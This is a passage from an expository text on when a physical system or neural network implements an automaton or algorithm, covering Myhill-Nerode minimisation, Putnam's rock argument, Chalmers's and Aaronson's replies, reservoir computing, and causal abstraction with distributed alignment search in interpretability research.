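Their method compares histories, the sequences of inputs that a device might already have received. Suppose the lamp must light exactly when the number of presses is a multiple of four. It should be dark after one press and after three, but one more press brings the totals to two and four, and the lamp should light only at four. A correct device must therefore be in different states after one press and after three. After one press and after five, every possible continuation calls for the same behaviour, so one state can serve for both. Grouping histories in this way gives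 four groups, and the smallest automaton has one state for each. Adding the same input to any two histories in a group gives two histories that again share a group, so each group has a definite successor.

Two inputs belong to the same group if every continuation gives the same answer for both. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can do a task exactly when the number of groups is finite. Checking brackets nested to any depth requires infinitely many groups, one for each number of brackets still open. *On the Use of Quasiorders in Formal Language Theory* (2020) states that when the number is finite, the smallest automaton is unique "modulo isomorphism", so any two smallest automata for the same task differ only in the names of their states.

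This result concerns deterministic automata, which have at most one next state for each state and input. A nondeterministic automaton may have several, and it accepts a string if any possible route ends in an accepting state. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) shows two nondeterministic automata for the same set of strings that are both smaller than the smallest deterministic one, but no renaming turns one into the other. This exception matters little for a physical computer or a network with fixed weights, because its present state and input determine its next state.

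The theorem also applies to devices with far more states than they need. If a device handles every possible input correctly, each state it can reach belongs to one of the groups, and this grouping is a preserved division. If a network with billions of possible states operated the lamp perfectly, its reachable states would fall into four blocks, one following another in a ring. A realist can fairly count these blocks as structure that no observer put there, and they give researchers something definite to look for in trained networks. But the blocks follow from the task and the network's success at it, so any other device that did the task perfectly would have them too, including a bare list of wired lamps. Researchers can therefore learn little from them about how this particular network works.

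The smallest automaton also doesn't always show how a task can be divided into parts. Gaži and Rovan give the example of checking that a string consists of some number of a's followed by at least one b, with the number of each a multiple of four. The smallest automaton for this has nine states: four to count the a's, four to count the b's, and one for strings that have broken the pattern. It can't be split in parallel the way the counter modulo 6 can. Yet two smaller machines running side by side can do the task if the string passes only when both accept it. One uses six states to check the number of a's and the order of the letters, and the other uses four to count the b's.

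Together these machines can reach twelve combinations of states, because the b-counter keeps running after the other machine has rejected the string. The smallest automaton merges the four rejecting combinations into one, which leaves nine states and no independent b-counter in the table. Hartmanis and Stearns had warned of such losses in 1962. Yoeli's remedy is to let blocks overlap. If the rejecting state belongs to all four of the b-counter's blocks, the next-state rule again carries each block into a single block. Someone who studied only the nine-state table and considered only non-overlapping blocks would wrongly rule out a separate counter that a real device might well contain.

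### Tests of limited length

The smallest automaton is guaranteed to be unique only when every continuation counts, however long, but tests of a real device can only cover continuations up to some length. In *Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages*, Santean, Campeanu and Yu (2001) studied *cover automata*, which must classify all strings up to a certain length correctly but may do anything with longer ones. A smallest cover automaton usually has fewer states than the smallest ordinary automaton for the same finite set of strings, but there may be several smallest ones.

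Suppose a lamp lights at the third press. Reproducing this pattern requires four states, one for each number of presses from 0 to 3. Nobody has tested a fourth press, so it could lead to any of the four states.

| Fourth press leads to | Lamp at press 4 | Lamp at press 5 | Lamp at press 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | off | off | off |
| State 1 | off | off | on |
| State 2 | off | on | off |
| State 3 | on | on | on |

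The automaton in the top row counts modulo 4, and the one in the bottom row detects whether there have been at least three presses. Both fit the tests perfectly and have the same number of states, but they decompose differently. The detector never returns to a state it has left, so it isn't a counter.

*Counting the Number of Minimal DFCA Obtained by Merging States* (2007) explains that the result can depend on the order in which similar states are merged. In the lamp example, no permitted test can distinguish the state after more than three presses from any of the four other states. It can be merged with any one of the four, but only one, because tests distinguish the four from each other. With one input symbol, a smallest ordinary automaton with n states can yield at most n − 1 different smallest cover automata. The lamp example reaches this limit with four, since the smallest ordinary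 automaton that accepts exactly three presses has five states.

Longer tests can solve the problem if the number of states has a known limit. If two automata with n states each differ on any input, they differ on one of at most 2n − 2 symbols. For four states that means six presses, and the table shows that six are enough to separate the counter from all three rivals. For a recurrent network with a hidden state of 65,536 bits, the limit is known but too large to help, because the tests would have to be longer than 2^65,536 symbols. A researcher who infers a small automaton from tests of a large network is therefore assuming that the network does nothing more complicated on longer inputs.

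Badr and Shipman (2018), in *The DFAs of Finitely Different Languages*, found that the smallest automata that are right about all but finitely many strings are not unique either. Language models add another difficulty, because the probabilities they produce are rarely identical after two different texts. A researcher could group texts whose predictions differ by no more than 0.05. But if the probability of "are" is 0.50 after one text, 0.55 after a second and 0.60 after a third, the second belongs with each of the others, while the first and third don't belong together. Sorting probabilities into fixed ranges makes the groups definite, but the researcher has to choose where each range begins.

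Tests of limited length can't establish whether a device has internal feedback. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* compares a network with feedback loops to one without them that gives the same outputs for at least four time steps. The network without loops passes each value it must store along a chain of units, one unit per step. Because the chains have a fixed length, the network loses each value once it reaches the end of its chain, but a four-step test can't reveal this.

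### Krohn-Rhodes decomposition

The counters modulo 6 and modulo 4 can each be split into simpler parts without adding states. Many automata can't, but Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (1965) that a cascade of simple parts can reproduce any finite automaton, provided that the cascade may have more states than the original. Each part is either a reset or reversible. On each input, a reset either keeps its value or takes a new one that doesn't depend on the old. A reversible part only shuffles its values, so one can work out the old value from the new one and the input. The reversible parts correspond to simple groups, which have a role like that of prime numbers in arithmetic. A counter modulo a prime number is an example of a reversible part.

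A counter modulo 6 splits into a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3. A counter modulo 4 splits into two counters modulo 2, with a carry from one to the other. Without the carry, the same two counters behave differently from the counter modulo 4, so a machine's behaviour depends on both its parts and the connections between them.

Under the theorem, an automaton can have more than one correct set of parts, although most ways of dividing up its states still fail. Any simple group that occurs in the original automaton's transitions must appear somewhere in every cascade that reproduces it, but the number and arrangement of parts can vary. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, give an eight-state circuit for which the front part of a cascade can be a bit that flips at every step or, equally well, a bit that never changes.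 Both choices rest on preserved divisions, and Hanson and Walker call the choice between them arbitrary.

### Two devices with one automaton

A complete account of an automaton's preserved divisions does not specify where a device stores its state. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, describe a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters. Its automaton is a ring of eight states. They designed two three-bit circuits for it, one using an orderly binary code and the other a randomly assigned one.

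| Quarters inserted | Binary circuit | Random-code circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or 8, when the barrier rises) | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 111 |
| 5 | 101 | 011 |
| 6 | 011 | 001 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

In the binary circuit, the leftmost bit flips with each coin, the middle bit flips when the leftmost is 1, and the rightmost flips when the other two are both 1. Influence runs only from left to right. In the random-code circuit, the leftmost bit depends on the other two, and they depend on it. Hanson and Walker designed the pair as an objection to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which feedback between parts is necessary. According to the theory, the random-code circuit has some consciousness and the binary circuit has none, yet Hanson and Walker think the circuits differ only by a permutation of labels. A defender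 can answer that the theory is about the wiring, which differs between the two circuits.

Both circuits preserve the division of the count into odd and even, since they have the same automaton. The binary circuit stores this parity in one bit. In the random-code circuit, parity can't be read from any single bit or by applying a single cut-off to a weighted sum of the three bits, but the three bits together always determine it.

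Converting one code into the other is a relabelling on paper, but the two circuits are physically different and can respond differently to the same intervention. If a technician flips the leftmost bit when both circuits are at 000, both move to 100. The binary circuit then behaves as if it had received one quarter, while the random-code circuit behaves as if it had received seven, so its next coin raises the barrier. Flipping this bit always changes the count by one in the binary circuit, but changes it by one, three or seven in the random-code circuit, depending on the state.

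Flipping bits would not expose every difference. A third tollbooth could use the binary code but get each next code from an eight-row lookup table instead of a carry circuit. Its bits would match the binary circuit's at every step, even after a technician flipped the same bits in both, because both devices assign the same successor to every code. To tell them apart, the technician would have to alter the mechanism that produces the next state, as with the ten-cell machine and the 40,960 lamps.

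## How a rock can be said to run any program, and the conditions that prevent it

A tollbooth circuit has eight states in a ring only after an engineer has decided which physical conditions count as the same state, for example by treating every voltage near five volts as a 1. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that anyone free to group physical conditions in any way can find the transitions of any automaton in any ordinary object, even a rock. Rings and preserved divisions survive renaming, but if Putnam was right, an observer may have put them there by choosing the groups.

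### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued against functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right organisation of internal states. On the computational version, a system has a mind if it runs the right automaton. A rock that runs every automaton would then also have a mind, so Putnam concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

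Putnam's construction follows an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. He assumes that an ordinary object never returns to the same complete physical condition, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. He calls the set of conditions the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. No condition belongs to two sets, so the rock goes through seven distinct states in order. To show that it runs an automaton that alternates between A and B, Putnam defines A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". Under these definitions the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The definitions use the clock only to pick out the conditions, and A and B are fixed sets of physical conditions.

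Other groupings of the same seven collections give other automata. The table also includes the two-switch counter, pressed once a minute, and an automaton that changes state twice and then stays in the last state.

| Minute from | Rock | Alternating automaton | Two-switch counter (A, B) | Automaton that stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | (0, 1) | 3 |
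| 12:03 | s4 | B | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | (0, 0) | 3 |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | (0, 1) | 3 |

The counter modulo 6 allowed only two non-trivial preserved divisions because its last state leads back to its first. The rock's seven states form an open line, so no state follows the seventh that could conflict with a grouping. If we ignore the names of the states, an automaton without inputs can follow only 22 patterns over seven steps, and the rock's states can be grouped to match any of them. In each pattern, the automaton either never repeats a state or visits k different states, with k between 1 and 6, and then returns to one of them.

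In the early 1990s, John Searle argued more informally that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. He thought the wall had so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, remarks that a reader could reasonably ask Searle to produce the pattern. Putnam's argument is harder to dismiss because it includes a procedure for matching physical states to the program's states.

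### What would have happened otherwise

The recipe covers only what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that it fails because an automaton's table also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have been slightly cooler and might have entered a condition outside all seven collections. Putnam argued that the rock's condition in one minute determines its condition in the next, but he assumed that we also know what the surroundings will do in that next minute. Chalmers rejects this assumption because it amounts to being told the answer.

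An automaton may also have states that it doesn't visit on a particular run. Suppose the alternating automaton has two more states, C and D, that alternate with each other but can't be reached from A or B. Putnam's map assigns no condition of the rock to C, so there is no fact about what the rock would do if it were in C. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, which is the record of a single run.

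Putnam had anticipated some of this, and objected that statements about what would have happened rely on comparing possible worlds for similarity, which is vague. Chalmers answers that he needs no such comparison, because he requires only that a system in state A goes to state B however it got into A, as a law of nature would require.

Chalmers then shows that this stricter requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever it is set. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states stand for A, B, A, B and so on, and with the dial at 2, they stand for C, D, C, D and so on. Every state of the automaton then corresponds to physical conditions that reliably lead to the right next state. Sprevak points out that anyone could supply the clock by putting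 a wristwatch inside the object. The clock must never run out of states, but Chalmers thinks most continuous physical systems probably contain one that meets this condition.

The ten-cell machine with 40,960 global states has no input, so a rock with a clock and a dial meets this requirement for its flat table too. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are the wrong formalism for describing a mind, because their state transitions never branch and can only form lines that end in loops. His result also weakens the claim that a computer is just its list of global states. Such a rock can satisfy that list, so the list must omit something that distinguishes the computer from the rock.

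When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on the input as well as the current state. A wind-up toy built to copy a person's actual day doesn't meet this condition, because it would make the same movements even if the day had gone differently, when the person would have responded differently. A clock doesn't meet it either, since it advances identically whatever the input. But Chalmers also gets around this by adding a part that records every input so far. Each possible sequence of inputs then leaves the object in a different physical condition, and the map can assign to that condition whichever state the automaton would have reached after the same sequence.

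The object must still produce the right outputs, which a rock can't do for most automata. Yet very different machines can have the same outputs. Chalmers compares a device that outputs 0 whatever it receives with one that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With the addition of a dial and a record of its inputs, the first device implements the second. Putnam had concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave. Chalmers adds another argument for this conclusion. All devices with the same behaviour share the smallest automaton that produces it. If the extra states of a larger automaton are mere detail, as many people would suppose, then two systems that behave alike can't differ in their minds.

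### Separate parts for separate components

Chalmers's solution is the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, such as the symbols in the cells of a tape, rather than a single item. Its rules specify each component's next value, given the present list and the input. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each component. Without that requirement, any system that satisfies the flat table could also be said to implement the combinatorial automaton, because an observer could define "the first component is 1" as a long list of whole states joined by "or".

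Recording the inputs is no longer enough. Suppose the automaton has three components, and each of the three regions keeps its own record of inputs. The first region's next condition depends only on its own record, but the automaton's rules will usually make the first component depend on the other two. Each region could copy all three records at every step, but the records would then triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long. Chalmers infers that any physically possible system that implements a complex automaton of this kind does so because its parts interact in the required way.

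For a short loop, a contrived device can be much smaller, such as two wheels with positions 1 to 4 that both advance one position at every press of a button. The left wheel's positions stand for A = 0, 1, 0, 1, and the right wheel's for B = 0, 0, 1, 1. Starting from position 1, the wheels go through (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), exactly like the two-switch counter, and each component has its own region. But if someone turns the left wheel alone from 1 to 2, the pair becomes (1, 0), and the next press takes it to (0, 0), whereas the real counter would go to (0, 1). The wheels have no carry, so they match the counter only while they stay in step.

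Separate regions are therefore not enough, because the parts must also behave correctly in combinations they don't normally reach. Critics can ask how many combinations that includes. On a strict reading, Chalmers's definition requires every physical condition grouped under A = 1 to work with every condition grouped under B = 0. That would include pairing a ten-year-old memory chip with a power supply in the condition it had when new. The pair might not work, but nobody would conclude that the computer had never run its program. On a loose reading, only combinations the device reaches by itself matter, and the two wheels satisfy the definition. A middle reading would exclude the wheels and allow for ageing, but stating it would require saying which changes count as ordinary wear.

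Chalmers admits that the system with the tripling records satisfies his definition, although he thinks it lacks the right causal structure. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that each part be causally relevant to the result, but he does not develop either idea. Sprevak judges that the definition does not block the triviality arguments. He also objects that translating a Turing machine into a combinatorial state automaton loses information. The automaton behaves the same way, but it puts the control state and the tape cells in one list without marking which entries are data and which govern the changes to the data. This is a serious loss for anyone who holds that a computer's memory is distinct from its control.

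In other cases the condition is too strict. Many computers use virtual memory, in which the operating system moves stored values around while programs refer to them by unchanging addresses, so a component may have no fixed region. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla holds that scientific practice leaves open whether a "memory location" is a physical place or an address, and that a designer can stipulate which is meant. Chalmers would say that the hardware implements one automaton, and that a purely mathematical relation links that automaton to the program's.

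### Natural groupings, mechanisms and meaning

Many readers first object to Putnam that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" isn't a real state. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed a restriction of this kind, which allows only groupings that are natural in some sense. The arguments he examines, as summarised in his *Online Papers*, imply that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour, and functionalists would welcome neither result.

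Neither Chalmers nor Sprevak thinks that requiring physical states to be natural does much to stop a rock from counting as running any program. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could serve this purpose. Sprevak points out that legitimate physical states are also disjunctions. A vast number of different arrangements of molecules give a rock the same thermal energy, and a desktop computer may hold the same value as signals in quite different components. The requirement also makes it harder to say, as people want to, that a machine of brass cogs runs the same program as a silicon one, because a gear position and a voltage have little in common physically. If they share anything, it is how the rest of each machine responds to them.

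In Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, which builds on that idea, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process its internal items according to rules that don't depend on what the items are made of. As Ma and Kanai describe it, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the mechanism determines which physical conditions share a name, because it treats those conditions alike. A rock has no parts with such a function. The account depends on what gives a mechanism its function, since a device designed to add might have an exact physical twin that formed by accident.

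A mechanism may also preserve more than one way of grouping its conditions. Suppose a gate accepts voltages from 0 to 10. It outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. If everything above 5 counts as 1 and the rest as 0, the gate computes "and". If everything above 2.5 counts as 1, it computes "or". High voltage means 1 in both readings, so the difference does not come from swapping true and false. The gate preserves both groupings, and so would a whole circuit of such gates. Connecting the circuit's output to a lamp that lights only above 5 volts would favour "and", but the choice would then depend on something outside the circuit.

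Philosophers such as Oron Shagrir and Michael Rescorla give that outside role to representation. On a representational account, physical conditions belong together if they stand for the same thing, so the gate computes "and" if every voltage below 5 stands for "false". Rescorla has argued that two machines with the same internal causes and effects can compute different functions on numbers if the communities that use them have different languages. Sprevak explains why this troubles cognitive scientists, who hope to explain the mind by the computations a brain performs. If what a brain computes depends in turn on someone's beliefs or interests, the explanation is circular. A theory that derived representation from non-mental facts would avoid the circle, but such a theory still has to be found.

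On Rescorla's own theory of implementation, a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it, including how it would respond to inputs that it doesn't receive. His example is a lift controller with two floors and four states, such as "door closed, first floor". To satisfy this description, a system must have a door that opens and closes and be able to travel between two floors. This excludes a rock, and also a box of switches with exactly the same pattern of transitions. Rescorla does not try to explain in general how a model gets the conditions under which it counts as accurate. He leaves that to scientists' established ways of using models, so a sceptic could read his theory as a sophisticated version of the claim that computation lies in the description.

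### Accepting every map and choosing among them

In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel accepts for the sake of argument that every reasonably complex physical system implements every computational model, but denies that this makes computation trivial. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which a pile of playing cards contains 52 things if we count cards and 1 if we count packs. With some ingenuity, we could find something to count that gives almost any number. Nobody infers from this that counting is trivial, because once we choose to count cards, the number depends only on the pile.

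Curtis-Trudel calls a way of grouping and naming physical conditions a *labelling scheme*, and treats it as the counterpart of "card" or "pack". A system implements a model only relative to a scheme. For the circuits in ordinary computers, engineers use a scheme that groups voltages near 0 together and voltages near 2 or 3 volts together, because they built the circuits to be stable there. Under that scheme a rock computes nothing, and whether a given chip contains an "and" gate is an empirical question. For a brain, researchers have to discover the appropriate scheme, and behaviour, anatomy and ease of use help to narrow the choice. He doubts that anyone will find a general rule for choosing schemes, since philosophers have no general rule for choosing scientific descriptions of any kind.

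Curtis-Trudel even suggests that Putnam's labelling lets us predict the rock, since we know that it will be in A next if it is in B now. But he passes over the difference between this scheme and a good one, which is fixed in advance and continues to work on new cases. An engineer can say which voltages will count as 1 before switching on a circuit, but nobody can say which conditions of the rock will count as A at 12:06 until the rock has reached them, so the "prediction" adds nothing to knowing the time. His view suits working scientists better than people hoping to explain minds by computation, because whether a creature has a mind presumably doesn't depend on which scheme a laboratory uses.

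### The cost of the map

To write out Putnam's map for a run of a million steps, someone must list a million collections of physical conditions and label each with the right state of the automaton. They can only find the right labels by working through the automaton's run themselves, because the rock contributes only the passage of time.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned this suspicion into a test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using a waterfall in place of the rock. Under the laws of physics, each starting condition of the water leads to a different final condition. Let s1 to sn be n starting conditions, and t1 to tn the final conditions they lead to. Let σ be any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n, perhaps one that encodes good chess moves. If we label each si with i and each ti with σ(i), the waterfall computes σ under those labels.

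To play chess with the waterfall, someone would have to convert a position into a condition of the water, let the water fall, and convert the final condition into a move. But to label the final condition with σ(i), they must already know σ(i), which is the move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. With a real chess computer, converting positions into voltages and voltages into moves is easy, and the machine does the hard part, which is choosing the move.

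Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The usual method is to show that every other problem in the class can be translated into the candidate problem. But a translator that is allowed polynomial time can solve the other problem without using the candidate, so every problem in the class would count as hardest. Theorists therefore restrict the translator, for example to a working memory of about log n bits for an input of n bits. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to implementation, arguing that the claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to a chess program's has content only if one can state the map between them using means too weak to solve either problem.

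A sceptic might reply that how easy the translation is depends on how one encodes the waterfall's conditions. Aaronson agrees that an encoding can already contain the answer. Factoring a number, for example, is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors. But he thinks such an encoding changes the problem, and that an encoding of the water which already contained chess moves would no longer describe only a waterfall.

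His proposal has the advantage of not depending on anyone's purposes, but it has limits. The conjecture about waterfalls is unproved. Complexity theory also concerns how the time and memory needed grow as problems get larger, whereas perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60. Aaronson generally answers this kind of objection by saying that growth rates have usually been a good guide in practice. For very easy tasks, the map needs far tighter restrictions. A map computed with log n bits of memory can count button presses by itself, so it could find the two-switch counter in anything that gives it the presses.

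The test also doesn't require a system to use any particular method. Looking up a move in an enormous table of chess positions takes little computation, so the table would pass as easily as a program that searches ahead. The test can show that the work happens inside the machine, but not which algorithm does it.

### A reservoir network in place of the rock

Kirby (2009), in *Putnamizing the Liquid State*, identified a practical technique in neural network research that resembles Putnam's rock. In this technique, *reservoir computing*, engineers use a recurrent network with random connections, called the reservoir, and never train it. Inputs disturb the reservoir, and the disturbances reverberate for a while, so its activations carry traces of earlier inputs. The engineers train only a readout, often a single layer of units, which receives the current input and the reservoir's activations.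 In 1988, Gallant and King used ten fixed cells in this way to learn parity.

A tank of water can serve as the reservoir in place of a neural network. In 2003 Fernando and Sojakka placed a transparent tank of water on an overhead projector, made waves at eight points, and used the projected ripples as the reservoir's state to help with pattern recognition. Philosophers had long imagined that a bucket of water might by chance have the organisation of a mind.

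Kirby compares the readout to Putnam's map, since it divides the reservoir's enormous range of states into a few regions and treats each as a state of the target automaton. Nobody designed the reservoir with those regions in mind, and if engineers retrain the readout from scratch, it may divide the states differently. But the readout has to give correct outputs, which limits how it can divide them, and the engineers hope it will also give correct outputs for sequences that weren't in the training data. Kirby concludes that some arbitrariness remains, but that the task prevents an interpreter from reading whatever they like into the reservoir.

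The readout in the parity experiment passes a version of Aaronson's test. It has no memory of its own, so it can't determine whether the number of earlier 1s was odd or even unless the reservoir's activations carry that information. So the reservoir does more than Putnam's rock but less than the counter. It resembles Chalmers's record of past inputs, and with a different readout the same reservoir could support a different automaton. The reservoir and readout together seem to track parity, but it's doubtful that the reservoir had a parity state before anyone trained the readout.

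Training a probe on a language model's activations sets up the same arrangement, with the model as the reservoir. The probe's success doesn't show that the model itself divides its states the way the probe does. But in a language model, unlike in the reservoir, the rest of the system also uses those activations, and an experimenter can alter them and see whether the rest of the model responds.

### Organisation that does not depend on the observer

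Ma and Kanai's 2026 defence of computational accounts of consciousness relies on responses of this sort. They grant that the naming of states is arbitrary, but distinguish it from decisions about where the system ends, which variables to use and which interventions to consider. The scientist makes those decisions, but they must be justified by evidence. Once they are made, Ma and Kanai argue, the system's own transitions determine the level of detail at which to describe its organisation.

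Ma and Kanai need this distinction to answer Alexander Lerchner, who argues that calling a physical condition a "readout" or a "hidden state" is already an act of labelling, so Piccinini's mechanisms depend on an observer too. They reply that a choice of variables, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system. A scientist who chooses badly will expect interventions to have effects that don't appear. Warming the rock slightly and watching what follows is enough to show that Putnam's grouping of its conditions fails by this standard.

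Their main illustration is a small Hopfield network, a recurrent network that settles into one of several stored patterns. If an experimenter flips one unit, the network either corrects the error or, if the change is large enough, moves to a different stored pattern. Renaming the units doesn't alter this behaviour. A lookup table could reproduce the network's outputs for every input, but changing the table's internal states would reveal no stored patterns or error correction. The ten-cell machine differs from the 40,960 lamps in a similar way, and the two wheels are excluded for the same reason.

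Ma and Kanai concede that their result is conditional, because they have no rule for deriving a system's boundary and variables from the system itself. They also mention several measures for finding the right level of detail and accept that these may disagree. A more damaging problem is that evidence can rule out a bad choice of variables and still leave more than one good choice. The two-switch counter can be correctly described using A and B, or using A and Q, where Q is 1 when the switches differ. Flipping Q while holding A fixed is physically the same as flipping B, so every prediction about interventions in one description has a counterpart in the other. Chalmers would choose A and B because they are separate switches. Researchers who study neural networks have already given up the requirement of separate parts, because they look for features in directions that run across many units.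 A 2025 proof shows how much a free choice of coordinates allows once that requirement is gone.

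## The proof that a network can be matched to any algorithm for its task

Interpretability researchers who give up the requirement of separate parts need another test of whether a network follows an algorithm. The usual test uses interventions, in which a researcher changes a value inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether both now give the same output. A simpler algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed system when the two respond alike to all such corresponding changes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues developed the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network from its weights and activations, but that these facts don't help anyone understand how it works.

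The formal definition treats both the network and the algorithm as lists of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule, for example by fixing its value at 1. Let L be the detailed system and H the algorithm. A function τ takes each complete state of L to a complete state of H, and a function ω takes each intervention on L to an intervention on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i under consideration,

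τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run gives the complete state that results. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and both routes must lead to the same state. With no intervention at all, the equation requires the network and the algorithm to give the same output for the same input.

The strict version, *constructive* abstraction, gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, built a small network by hand that does this for the task of comparing two pairs of items. One unit holds the amount by which the first item exceeds the second, another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and each holds 0 in place of a negative number. These two units are equal only when the items are alike, so together they correspond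 to the variable "the first two are alike". In networks that learn the task from examples, the variables are less neatly separated by unit, so researchers first allow a change of coordinates and then look for a separate set of coordinates for each variable.

### A circuit with a missing variable

The two circuits that compare pairs of items illustrate the effect of a change of coordinates. Their inputs, A1 to A4, are each 0 or 1, and they output 1 when the items match in both pairs or in neither. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. The B circuit computes B1 = XNOR(A1, A2) and B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), then outputs XNOR(B1, B2). The D circuit also computes D1 = XNOR(A1, A2), but it computes the final answer, D2, directly from all four items and copies it to the output.

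No part of the D circuit holds B2, but XNOR(D1, D2) always equals it. For example, on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the output is 0. In the D circuit, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so XNOR(D1, D2) is 0, the same as B2.

Interventions are a harder test. Suppose an experimenter runs the B circuit on 1, 1, 0, 1 but replaces B1 with its value on another input, 1, 0, 0, 0. The first pair differs in the second input, so B1 becomes 0. B2 is still 0, so the output changes to 1. In the D circuit, copying D1 from the second input's run into the first leaves D2 at 0, and the output is wrong. The output is right if the experimenter converts D1 and D2 to B1 and B2, swaps B1, and then converts back.

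| Step | Run on 1, 1, 0, 1 | Run on 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of (D1, D2) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Re-expressed as (D1, XNOR(D1, D2)) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| First coordinate copied from the other run | (0, 0) | |
| Converted back to (D1, D2) | (0, 1) | |
| Output | 1 | |

Fixing B1 at 0 and converting back to the D circuit fixes D1 at 0 and also changes D2's rule, so that D2 detects whether the second pair differs.

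On the account that Geiger and colleagues defend, the D circuit implements the B circuit's algorithm if conversions of this kind are allowed. They acknowledge that many people will feel that the D circuit doesn't. One reason is that the conversion itself computes an XNOR, and the whole B circuit contains only three XNORs.

### Distributed alignment search

The steps in the table are also the steps of *distributed alignment search*, a method that Atticus Geiger and co-workers introduced for trained networks. An experimenter chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables. An invertible *alignment map* converts the layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and replaces the coordinates for one variable in the first run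 with those from the second. The inverse map then converts the mixed coordinates back into activations, and the rest of the network runs on them.

Making the same replacement in the algorithm gives the output that the network should have produced. At first the alignment map is arbitrary and the two outputs often differ. Training adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs match as often as possible. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of new interchange interventions after which the two outputs match. Training and scoring compare only outputs, so any map that gets the outputs right counts as a match.

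The original method used only rotations of the activation space. A rotation blends the units in fixed proportions, which is enough to isolate a variable spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match a trained network to the B circuit's algorithm by assigning sets of units to variables, but succeeded after rotating a layer's activations. No rotation could carry out the conversion in the table. If the four values of (D1, D2) are the corners of a square, the conversion swaps (0, 0) with (0, 1) and leaves the other two corners in place.

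The definition of causal abstraction allows nonlinear maps as well as linear ones such as rotations. Researchers restrict themselves to linear maps because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions or flat subspaces of their activation space.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows the alignment map to be any invertible function. Its Theorem 1 states that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some such map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. This covers chains of interventions, in which a value is copied from a run that already contained a copied value. It does not cover interventions that set a variable to a value no input could produce.

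The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. Texts satisfy this.
2. Every layer preserves the whole input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, some activations lead the rest of the network to prefer any given output strictly over all the others.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each of its variables can have a coordinate of its own, in layers that respect the order of the computation, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
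5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that produces the same outputs as the network on the task. If the network makes mistakes, the algorithm must make the same ones. The theorem also covers only deterministic algorithms without loops. Within these limits, it implies that causal abstraction can't distinguish between different methods of computing the same function, though researchers wanted it for that purpose.

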